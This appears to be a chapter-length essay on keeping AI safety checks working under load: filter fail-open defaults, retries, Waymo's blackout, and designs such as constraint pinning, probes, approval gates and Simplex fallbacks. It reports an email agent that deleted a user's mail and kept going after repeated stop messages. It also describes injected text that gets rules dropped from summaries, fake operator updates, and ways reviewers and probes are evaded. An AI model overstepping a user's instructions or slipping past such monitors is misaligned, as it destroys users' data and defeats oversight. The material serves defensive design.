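A few months later, after engineers fixed a Netflix outage, Android devices sent a burst of pre-fetches at 12 times the usual rate. At the worst point, only 20% of the pre-fetches succeeded, but more than 99.4% of viewers' requests did, even though the service was refusing over half of all traffic. Nobody ran the old rule alongside the new one during the incident, but the earlier test makes it likely that the new rule protected viewers' requests.

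According to InfoQ (2025), Netflix has since extended the method to its data services, which now keep writes and drop reads because a program can easily repeat a read but a lost write may mean lost data. That criterion would suit agents, whose actions also differ in how easily somebody can undo or repeat them. But a Netflix device labels each request with its type in a header, so the server can reject a pre-fetch without reading the rest of the request. Agents' commands have no such label to show, for example, whether deleting a folder is a harmless cleanup or a disaster.

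### How retries prolong an overload

The burst at Netflix came after the engineers had repaired the original fault, presumably because the devices had saved up requests during the outage. Retries can have a similar effect and can keep a service overloaded indefinitely.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. A fault stops it for a minute and a queue builds up. By the time the service reaches a request, the program that sent it has given up waiting and sent it again. If each program tries three times, the service receives:

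600 × 3 = 1,800 attempts a second

Even after the fault is gone and real demand is back to 600, the queue keeps growing because the service spends its time producing answers that nobody is waiting for any more. Old copies of SERVICER similarly clogged Apollo 11's computer until a restart cleared them.

Refusing requests quickly helps, but refusals also use processor time. Google warns that a server can become overloaded even though it spends most of its time turning requests away. Google therefore limits each program's retries to 10% of its requests, in addition to the limit of three attempts. In the example, that gives:

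600 × 1.1 = 660 attempts a second

This is well below 1,000, so the queue drains. Many retries also suggest that neighboring servers are overloaded, so a server that receives them can reply with an error that tells the sender not to try again.

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If three layers each make three attempts, one user request can become 27. Google's rule is that only the layer directly above the failure should retry. This is harder to enforce with an agent, because the harness may retry a failed call and the model may then make the call again. Claude Code's growing intervals between retries at least give a busy service some time to recover.

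### AI filters that don't answer in time

Several companies document what happens when one of their AI safety checks doesn't respond. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check for violence, hate, attempts to trick the model and other problems in the prompts and answers of models Microsoft hosts. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can call an outside security service before an agent uses a tool.

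Google's filter, Model Armor, behaves differently in two Google products, which Google Cloud describes in *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* and *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*. MuleSoft, whose software can sit between an application and an AI model, offers a connection to Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails.

| Check | Default when the check can't run | What the customer can see or change |
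|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter | Fails open: the answer goes out unfiltered | An error note inside the response |
| Microsoft's Copilot Studio, outside security service | Fails open: the agent uses the tool | An administrator can choose to block instead |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor on the agent platform | Fails open: the request continues unscreened | Screening results, if the customer turns on logging |
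| Google Cloud's Model Armor in Discovery Engine | Fails closed: the service rejects the request | The customer can choose to fail open |
| MuleSoft's connection to Amazon's filter | Fails closed: an error after five seconds | The customer can choose to fail open |

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code belongs with the last two, since it blocks the action or asks a person.

The error note from Microsoft's content filter is easy to miss because the response still has a success code and gives the same reason for stopping as a normal answer. Microsoft recommends that developers check further down in the response for "content_filter_error" and decide how to handle it. If a developer doesn't do this, the application's users can't tell that the filter didn't run.

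Google warns that its agent platform "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses." If the customer has set Model Armor, the screening service, to block, the platform still reports problems with permissions and quotas. The customer should therefore learn of an exceeded quota but may not notice a brief failure inside Model Armor.

The Copilot Studio check matters most for agents because it covers actions. The outside service has one second to reply, and if it doesn't, "the agent assumes approval," according to Microsoft's announcement of the feature. In Microsoft's example for developers, a security service blocks an email because of a suspicious address in the blind-copy field. If that reply took 1.1 seconds under the default setting, the agent would already have gone ahead with the email.

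A one-second limit also makes it hard to use a model that reasons at length, and a security service is more likely to miss the limit when it is busy. The agents would then go unchecked just when many of them were acting at once. Microsoft still labels the setup instructions as a preview, so the default may change.

By default, Amazon lets a customer run one kind of guardrail check up to 1,500 times a minute, according to AWS's *Quotas*, and it can refuse checks in a sudden burst even if the total for the minute is lower. A company with 500 agents that each act every 15 seconds would need 2,000 checks a minute. The company's own code determines what happens when the 500 checks over the limit are refused. AWS's troubleshooting advice suggests counting refused checks when an application stops responding to its users, which implies that some applications in effect fail closed.

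Copilot Studio's check on actions fails open, whereas Discovery Engine's text filter fails closed. The reverse would make more sense, because a deleted database is harder to put right than a harmful answer. A model's training still gives some protection against a harmful answer, and a person may read the answer before acting on it. Finisky's explanation, that software makers put the user's experience first, fits only the first three rows of the table. The documentation describes only how each check fails, not how often, so the defaults can't be used to estimate how many requests go through unchecked.

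### An instruction lost from a real inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, gave her email access to an open-source agent called OpenClaw, which she ran on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot in a blog post.

Yue wrote that the arrangement had been working well on her "toy inbox." Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction." It then began to delete her email.

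The screenshot shows the agent's commands alongside the messages Yue sent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the program by hand.

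The diagnosis is Yue's own, and no formal investigation has confirmed it. It is plausible because Wang and colleagues repeatedly reproduced the failure in a laboratory version of the incident. But their agents occasionally deleted emails even when the summary had kept the rule, so a lost instruction is not the only possible cause.

Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent continued after 6:01, because the earlier compaction could not have removed the new messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot is compatible with both. In either case, Yue was trying to stop the agent through the same conversation in which instructions had already failed to restrain it. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on the model, just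 as Apollo's two-key escape from a restart loop didn't depend on the program that kept failing.

The small inbox had been a poor test because it never filled the context, much as Apollo's simulators never reproduced the radar fault.

Two public databases give different accounts of how much damage the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete emails" and cites a single news report. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written entry, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue described deletion but gave no number.

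Her account is good evidence that this failure can happen outside a laboratory, to somebody who works on AI safety, but it can't show how often it happens. People whose agents waited for permission had no reason to post about it, and nobody knows how many users gave OpenClaw a similar instruction. Counting database entries wouldn't help either, because the count mostly reflects which failures reporters wrote about.

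### A blackout and a queue of questions

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its public account of the day, explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that its choice is the safest. Waymo (2026) added in a filing to California's regulator the following month that the car waits until somebody answers.

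The first lights failed around noon, and for about five hours the cars had few problems. At roughly 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, the staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called the company that day to ask it to remove the cars, so Waymo may not have made the decision entirely on its own.

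Waymo acknowledges that a surge of requests for human confirmation delayed its cars and that the delayed cars added to congestion. It had little reason to exaggerate either point.

How much they added is harder to establish. Waymo's filing counts 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. But the count includes stops that had nothing to do with dark lights, such as cars stuck behind other traffic. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its summary of a city hearing (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve the cars in at least 63 other cases. (The summary also says that over 1,500 taxis stalled, which evidently confuses stops with cars.)

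Waymo introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution and believes they worked well in smaller outages. On a normal day, only a few cars request confirmation at a time, for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds may request it for the same reason within the same hour. A company that staffs for the average day will then have too few people, however quickly they work.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not clear the cars already on the street. The agency says that 42 is an undercount, since its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork, and that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate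 from those of the blackout.

The backlog affected a second safety channel, the telephone line that emergency services can use to have a Waymo car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo later told the city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed answers on this line too.

There had been a warning. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the line five times without an effective response, according to SFMTA.

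### When stopping blocks the road

The waiting cars failed closed, as a cautious designer might want. Entering a dark intersection by mistake can kill somebody, while waiting ten seconds for an answer causes a small delay, so stopping is probably the right choice for a single car that gets a prompt answer.

Stopping was the wrong choice for cars that waited many minutes in traffic lanes, and even a few such cases show that stopping is not always safe. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was dispatched at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo, at a January conference with the regulator, spoke of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

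A stopped car still takes up road that others need, much as a waiting Apollo job kept its core set. An AI agent that pauses for approval can do similar harm if it has locked a shared file or reserved the last items in stock. The pause protects against the agent's next mistake, but others still can't use what the agent is holding.

It also matters where a system stops. The car industry's standard for driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a condition, so that pausing in a live traffic lane would not qualify. Waymo's cars were capable of more than that, since after the company suspended the service, it directed them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

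### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights spike, so that it can act before the backlog grows. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the lights are off. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo product director Chinmay Jain as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

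This is load shedding applied to a safety check. Waymo decided in advance that its cars could do without one kind of human confirmation in a blackout, which should free its staff for other questions. The decision may well be right. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but this is weak evidence that the confirmations were unnecessary, because the figure includes both crossings that a person confirmed and those the cars made alone.

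Waymo also described more training for emergency line staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. It declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how the cars would cope with a different emergency, such as an earthquake, that raised questions Waymo hadn't answered in advance.

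## Designs that keep safety checks running under load

More work usually needs more checking, as Waymo's remote staff found during the blackout. A designer can make checks depend less on the agent's own workload by moving them into a protected list of rules, a second model or fixed code.

### Rules kept outside the summary

The smallest change is to keep a copy of the rules outside the summary. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate buffer that compaction never touches. After each compaction, it restores them word for word and checks that they are there. Compaction without pinning led seven models to break rules in 30% of runs, and pinning cut that to zero. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

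Pinning also guards against sabotage. An attacker who can only plant text in a document the agent reads may still get a rule dropped from the summary. When the planted text included an instruction to save space by leaving out policy notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in 65% of runs. Chen's pinning tests used simpler planted texts, and violations stayed at zero. Pinning should also work against more sophisticated texts, because a pinned rule never depends on the summary.

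Pinning the rule did not make the models overcautious either. Three models completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit, when the rule was pinned. They completed 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

Chen then tried to break the method, with 60 runs for each test:

| Test | Runs in which models broke the pinned rule |
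|---|---|
| 15 unrelated rules pinned alongside it | 0% |
| A tool result announcing that the policy no longer applied, later summarized | 2% |
| A recent message posing as a policy update from the operator | 17% |
| The same message, with the pinned rule marked as impossible to override | 10% |

The fake update worked because it reached the model as text, just as a real one would. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that nothing in the conversation can imitate. A settings page that only the operator can open would be one. The result with 15 extra rules is less reassuring than it looks, because the request concerned only one rule and the model didn't have to follow all 16 at once.

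Rules have to be identified before they can be pinned. An operator can do that for a company policy, but users scatter their rules through a conversation. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to find these rules by reading each user message as it arrives. They prompted it to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, the harness adds a one-sentence version to a list, which it attaches to the summary after compaction.

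| Type of record | Rules in the summary | Rules in the separate list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

The compliance test offered two answers, one of which followed the rule, so guessing would score 50%. Models given only the summary did little better.

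The extractor took at most 13 seconds for a chat record with about 257 user messages, or roughly 0.05 seconds a message. It does this work during the conversation, so the work doesn't all have to be done when the context is full.

The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as drafting emails for the user to send. In the chat records it caught only 82.7% of these, so it missed about one in six of the rules most likely to prevent damage. The prompt also tells the model to discard doubtful cases. It would be wiser to keep doubtful safety rules, since an unnecessary rule takes up only a few dozen tokens, while an agent missing a rule it needs may lose someone's email. The extractor reads only what the user types, so it would miss a policy in a file the agent opens. The list of rules also only grows, because the design has no step for removing a rule that the user withdraws.

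Even a perfect list is still only text, and an agent may break a restated rule, as some did in the inbox experiment.

### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on a few

Having a second model review every action is expensive, so developers screen every action with a cheaper check and send only the suspicious ones to a better reviewer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic did this for filters that stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their first two-stage system ran a small model on every exchange and a model about three times as expensive on the 10% or so that the small one flagged. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, then for every 100 exchanges:

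100 × 1/3 ≈ 33 units for the first stage

10 × 1 = 10 units for the second stage

The lighter first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the computation. To reduce the total further, the researchers replaced that stage with a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, and it passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage.

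| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses that hired attackers found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

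The saving is certain, but the gain in security is less so, because one more discovery would have put the last system behind the previous two.

Google DeepMind uses similar probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a model that reads the same text. They also found that some probes stop working when the context is very long:

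| Classifier | Attacks missed in very long contexts | False alarms in very long contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole text | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 6.1% | 0.7% |

In a context of up to a million tokens, a probe that averages its scores misses a short harmful request because the rest of the text dilutes it. A probe that uses the highest score raises false alarms, because nearly every text that long contains something that looks suspicious. The third probe avoids both problems. A developer who tested the averaging probe only on short prompts would not have discovered that it fails on long ones.

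Kramár and colleagues got their best results by letting the third probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Attacks were still difficult to catch when another model had hidden the request in a story. The probe alone missed 42% of these, and Flash missed 21%.

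Claude Code's reviewer, which screens actions, makes more mistakes than the two companies' text filters. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and on 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted. The quick first stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

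The miss rate depends heavily on the test. In a later study, Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which the reviewer missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer.

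### Twelve actions a second

Suppose a company's agents attempt 12 actions a second and the model that reviews them can handle ten. After a minute, the queue and the delay for a new action are:

(12 − 10) × 60 = 120 actions

120 ÷ 10 = 12 seconds

After an hour the delay is 12 minutes. The company could make every action wait for review, review only as many as it has time for, or put a filter that uses little compute in front of the reviewer.

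To compare these policies, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, or about 43 an hour, and that the reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous ones it sees. The filter clears 90% of all actions, including 5% of the dangerous ones. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

| Policy | Actions waiting after a minute | Dangerous actions that get through per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Make every action wait | 120 | 4 |
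| Review a random ten of every 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Filter first, then review what it flags | 0 | 6 |

Making every action wait lets the fewest through. The queue may also be much shorter than 120, because an agent that is waiting for a verdict usually can't attempt anything else. Sixty agents that each act every five seconds produce 12 actions a second. If each has to wait, they slow down until they produce ten:

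60 agents ÷ 10 reviews a second = 6 seconds per action

That delay is only one second. The long queue forms when actions keep arriving despite the delay, for instance because agents send several at once or resend requests that have timed out.

The main risk of blocking is that work stalls, perhaps while an agent holds a resource that others need. Users may also lose patience and switch the check off. Before Anthropic made automatic review the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled.

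Sampling keeps the work moving but lets one action in six through unseen, and a persistent agent makes the odds worse. If an agent attempts the same forbidden action four times, the chance that at least one attempt escapes review is:

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

A limit on refusals helps. Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and turns to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. The company could also choose which actions to sample by their possible harm, so that it always reviews payments and deletions and skips only actions that a user can easily reverse.

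With the lightweight filter, only 1.2 actions a second reach the reviewer, which could clear a backlog of 120 in about 14 seconds. But the reviewer never sees an action that the filter has wrongly cleared. The filter must also keep up with all 12 actions a second, and it no longer reduces the reviewer's load if it flags too much. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a filter for toxic text whose poorly placed threshold sent most items on to the stage that uses more compute. An emergency could have the same effect by making many actions look unusual at once. The company therefore still needs a rule for which actions wait and which go ahead when the reviewer falls behind.

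### Approval gates and stop commands

Code that always requires a person's approval before a certain kind of action needs almost no computing time, and an agent's arguments can't change its result. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies a user's "deny" and "ask" rules before it consults the reviewing model. A user could therefore require approval for every call to a delete tool. That rule would hold even if the summary had omitted "don't act until I tell you to" and the reviewing model was overloaded.

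Some approval gates block fewer actions than their users expect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, when an agent requested two actions in one step and only one needed approval, the framework carried out the other while the person was still deciding. For example, if an agent requests a refund that needs approval and a confirmation email that doesn't, the customer gets the email even if the person then rejects the refund.

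Khan first showed this with small test programs that used no language model. Of 1,200 live runs with real models, 215 leaked, and a leak followed every time a model produced this pattern of steps. How often models produce the pattern depends on the task. In ordinary customer-service episodes from a standard test, they made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. Cancellation was also unreliable, because an agent's last action could take effect after the framework had reported that the run was over.

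Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It holds an action until the person decides, discards it if they reject it, removes duplicates, and blocks anything further from a cancelled run. It stopped every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It can admit about 12,000 actions a second, so it is unlikely to become the bottleneck. These protections only work if every action goes through the gate. Khan can enforce that for network traffic, but a tool that writes directly to a shared folder could bypass it.

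A pending approval also has to survive compaction. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes that the software save the complete request, including the tool's exact settings, outside the agent. When the person approves, the software carries out the saved version, even if the request is no longer in the agent's context. The agent can do other work while it waits, which avoids a stall but is safe only if every other risky action needs approval too.

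The person who approves is then the part of the system most likely to be overloaded. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed level. Careful developers may well do better than 13.6%, since the testers weren't working on their own code and Anthropic was promoting the alternative, but these caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

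Users seem to pay more attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so an email agent should probably show one list of 40 proposed deletions instead of asking 40 times.

Stopping an agent is a separate problem. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her email, wrote in the post that Willison reproduces, "I couldn’t stop it from my phone." OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases that end a run when sent as the entire message, including "stop" and "do not do that." "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so by default it would go to the model as another instruction, and the model might keep deleting. A user can choose a setting that makes any new message end the current run. But the user has to ask the agent to end any program it has left running in the background.

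A stronger stop button would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox. Nothing the agent had already planned could then take effect, whether or not the model cooperated.

### Reserved capacity and time partitions

An approval request or a stop command can still get stuck behind ordinary work unless it has its own capacity. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* recommends a separate running environment for each priority level, and dedicated model capacity for agents that must respond quickly. When all agents share one pool, a busy background agent slows down the agents that people are waiting for. AWS separates agents that serve users directly from background work. A developer who copies this design should give the safety reviewer the same protected capacity as user-facing agents, even when the agent it reviews runs in the background.

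AWS also describes an alarm that goes off when a context is 80% full. If a harness compacts the context later than that, the alarm would leave time to save the rules before compaction.

Aircraft computers reserve capacity more strictly. Under ARINC 653, a standard for running several avionics programs on one computer, the operating system divides time into a repeating frame and gives each program fixed windows within it. When a window ends, the operating system suspends the program even if it hasn't finished. Each program also has its own memory.

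If a schedule reserves 20 milliseconds of every 100 for a safety check, a display program stuck in an endless loop can't use that time. Unlike the "boxcar" timetable that Apollo's designers rejected, this schedule keeps working when a program runs over its time, and the overrun delays only that program.

The disadvantages are waste and delay. If the check needs only 5 milliseconds, the other 15 normally go unused. A request that arrives just after the window closes waits 80 milliseconds for the next one.

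A company could partition its computing in a similar way by setting aside some processors for the reviewing model. Fixed time windows are harder to use because each must be long enough for the check to finish, so they suit a one-word verdict much better than a review that involves lengthy reasoning. Researchers don't appear to have tested time partitions with language-model agents.

### A simple controller in reserve

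Protected time keeps a check running, but something must still control the system after the check rejects the agent's plan. The Simplex architecture provides a backup controller for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to the problem of trying out complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment. It pairs a controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee with one simple enough for engineers to trust, and a monitor selects which one controls the system.

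The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. Suppose an AI system drives a car at 20 meters a second, and the trusted controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 meters a second every second. The stopping distance is:

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 meters

If the monitor checks every half second, the car may travel another 10 meters before the monitor reacts. The monitor must therefore take over whenever an obstacle is within 50 meters, even if the AI system has a sensible plan to steer around it. A monitor that runs late may not stop the car in time, so the monitor and the brakes need computing time that the AI system cannot use. Apollo's hardware detectors were independent in this way.

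*GURU* (2026) describes a Simplex design for engineering and flight operations. AI agents do the demanding work, validated programs such as a collision-avoidance algorithm serve as backups, and a rules engine selects between them. The design is possible because these fields already have trusted programs that can serve as backups.

Nobody has a verified program for answering email, so an email agent's trusted controller would have to do much less. It would leave new messages in the inbox and alert the user, without sending or deleting anything. Pausing like this is acceptable for email, where a few hours' delay rarely matters, but it would be a poor fallback for a car, as Waymo's stopped taxis showed.

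Much recent work on Simplex and language models consists of proposals. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that such systems typically have neither a verified fallback nor an exact definition of when it should take over. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex to AI agents an open question because they fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses an independent evaluator to judge a model's proposals for industrial plants, but as a benchmark it cannot take control.

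Simplex should also let engineers replace the model without proving the system safe again, since the proof covers only the gate and the fallback. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a widely used way of certifying the gate does not allow this. A developer who upgrades the model every few months should therefore repeat the certification tests each time.

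### A restart list for an email agent

Apollo's phase tables listed the work that the computer had to resume after a restart. The table below is a draft of the same kind of list for an agent that sorts, answers and deletes a user's email.

| Item | After compaction | Where the harness keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's standing rules, word for word | Must return | A file outside the context |
| Permissions the user has given or withdrawn, with their limits | Must return | The same file |
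| The current request, in the user's own words | Must return | The same file |
| Actions waiting for approval | Must return, as references | The approval software |
| Emails already sent or deleted | Must return, as totals and a pointer | The log of tool calls |
| Emails the agent has read, and search results | May go | The mailbox |
| Unsent drafts | May go | The drafts folder |
| The agent's earlier reasoning | May go | Nowhere |

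The request needs the user's own words because a summary can change the job, as one did in the inbox experiment.

Some cases need a person:

- Two rules conflict, or it is unclear whether a new message changes an old rule.
- The agent tried to send or delete something and never learned whether it worked.
- An email or a tool result claims that the rules have changed.
- The agent wants to delete something for the first time since compaction.

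The harness should switch the agent's tools to read-only before it compacts the context. It then restores the list, compares each item with the stored copy, and turns sending and deleting back on only if every item matches. If the comparison fails or times out, the tools stay read-only. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) assigns budgets, escalation and safe-halt rules to a supervisor separate from the model that plans, and that supervisor should also run this procedure.

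The essentials may still not fit in the context. The rules are rarely the cause, since 40 rules at 47 tokens each take only 1,880. A full record of actions is a more likely cause, since an inbox of 460 emails would need 13,800 tokens at 30 per email. The list of essentials therefore keeps only totals and a pointer. If the context is still too full, the harness can split the job into batches of perhaps 50 emails.

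The harness can also turn rules into code. If the user has said never to delete anything, the harness can remove the delete tool, so the rule no longer depends on the context. This is worth doing for the most important rules even when the context has plenty of room, because a model may not follow every rule that fits.

If none of this frees enough room, the agent should stay read-only and ask the user which part of the job to give up. The model shouldn't shorten the rules to make them fit, since they are kept in a list so that it doesn't summarize them. Compacting again won't help, just as Apollo's last three restarts did not cure its overload.

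A developer can test the list by forcing compactions at random moments, much as the MIT engineers tested theirs with the restart button. The most useful moment to force one is just before the agent deletes something.
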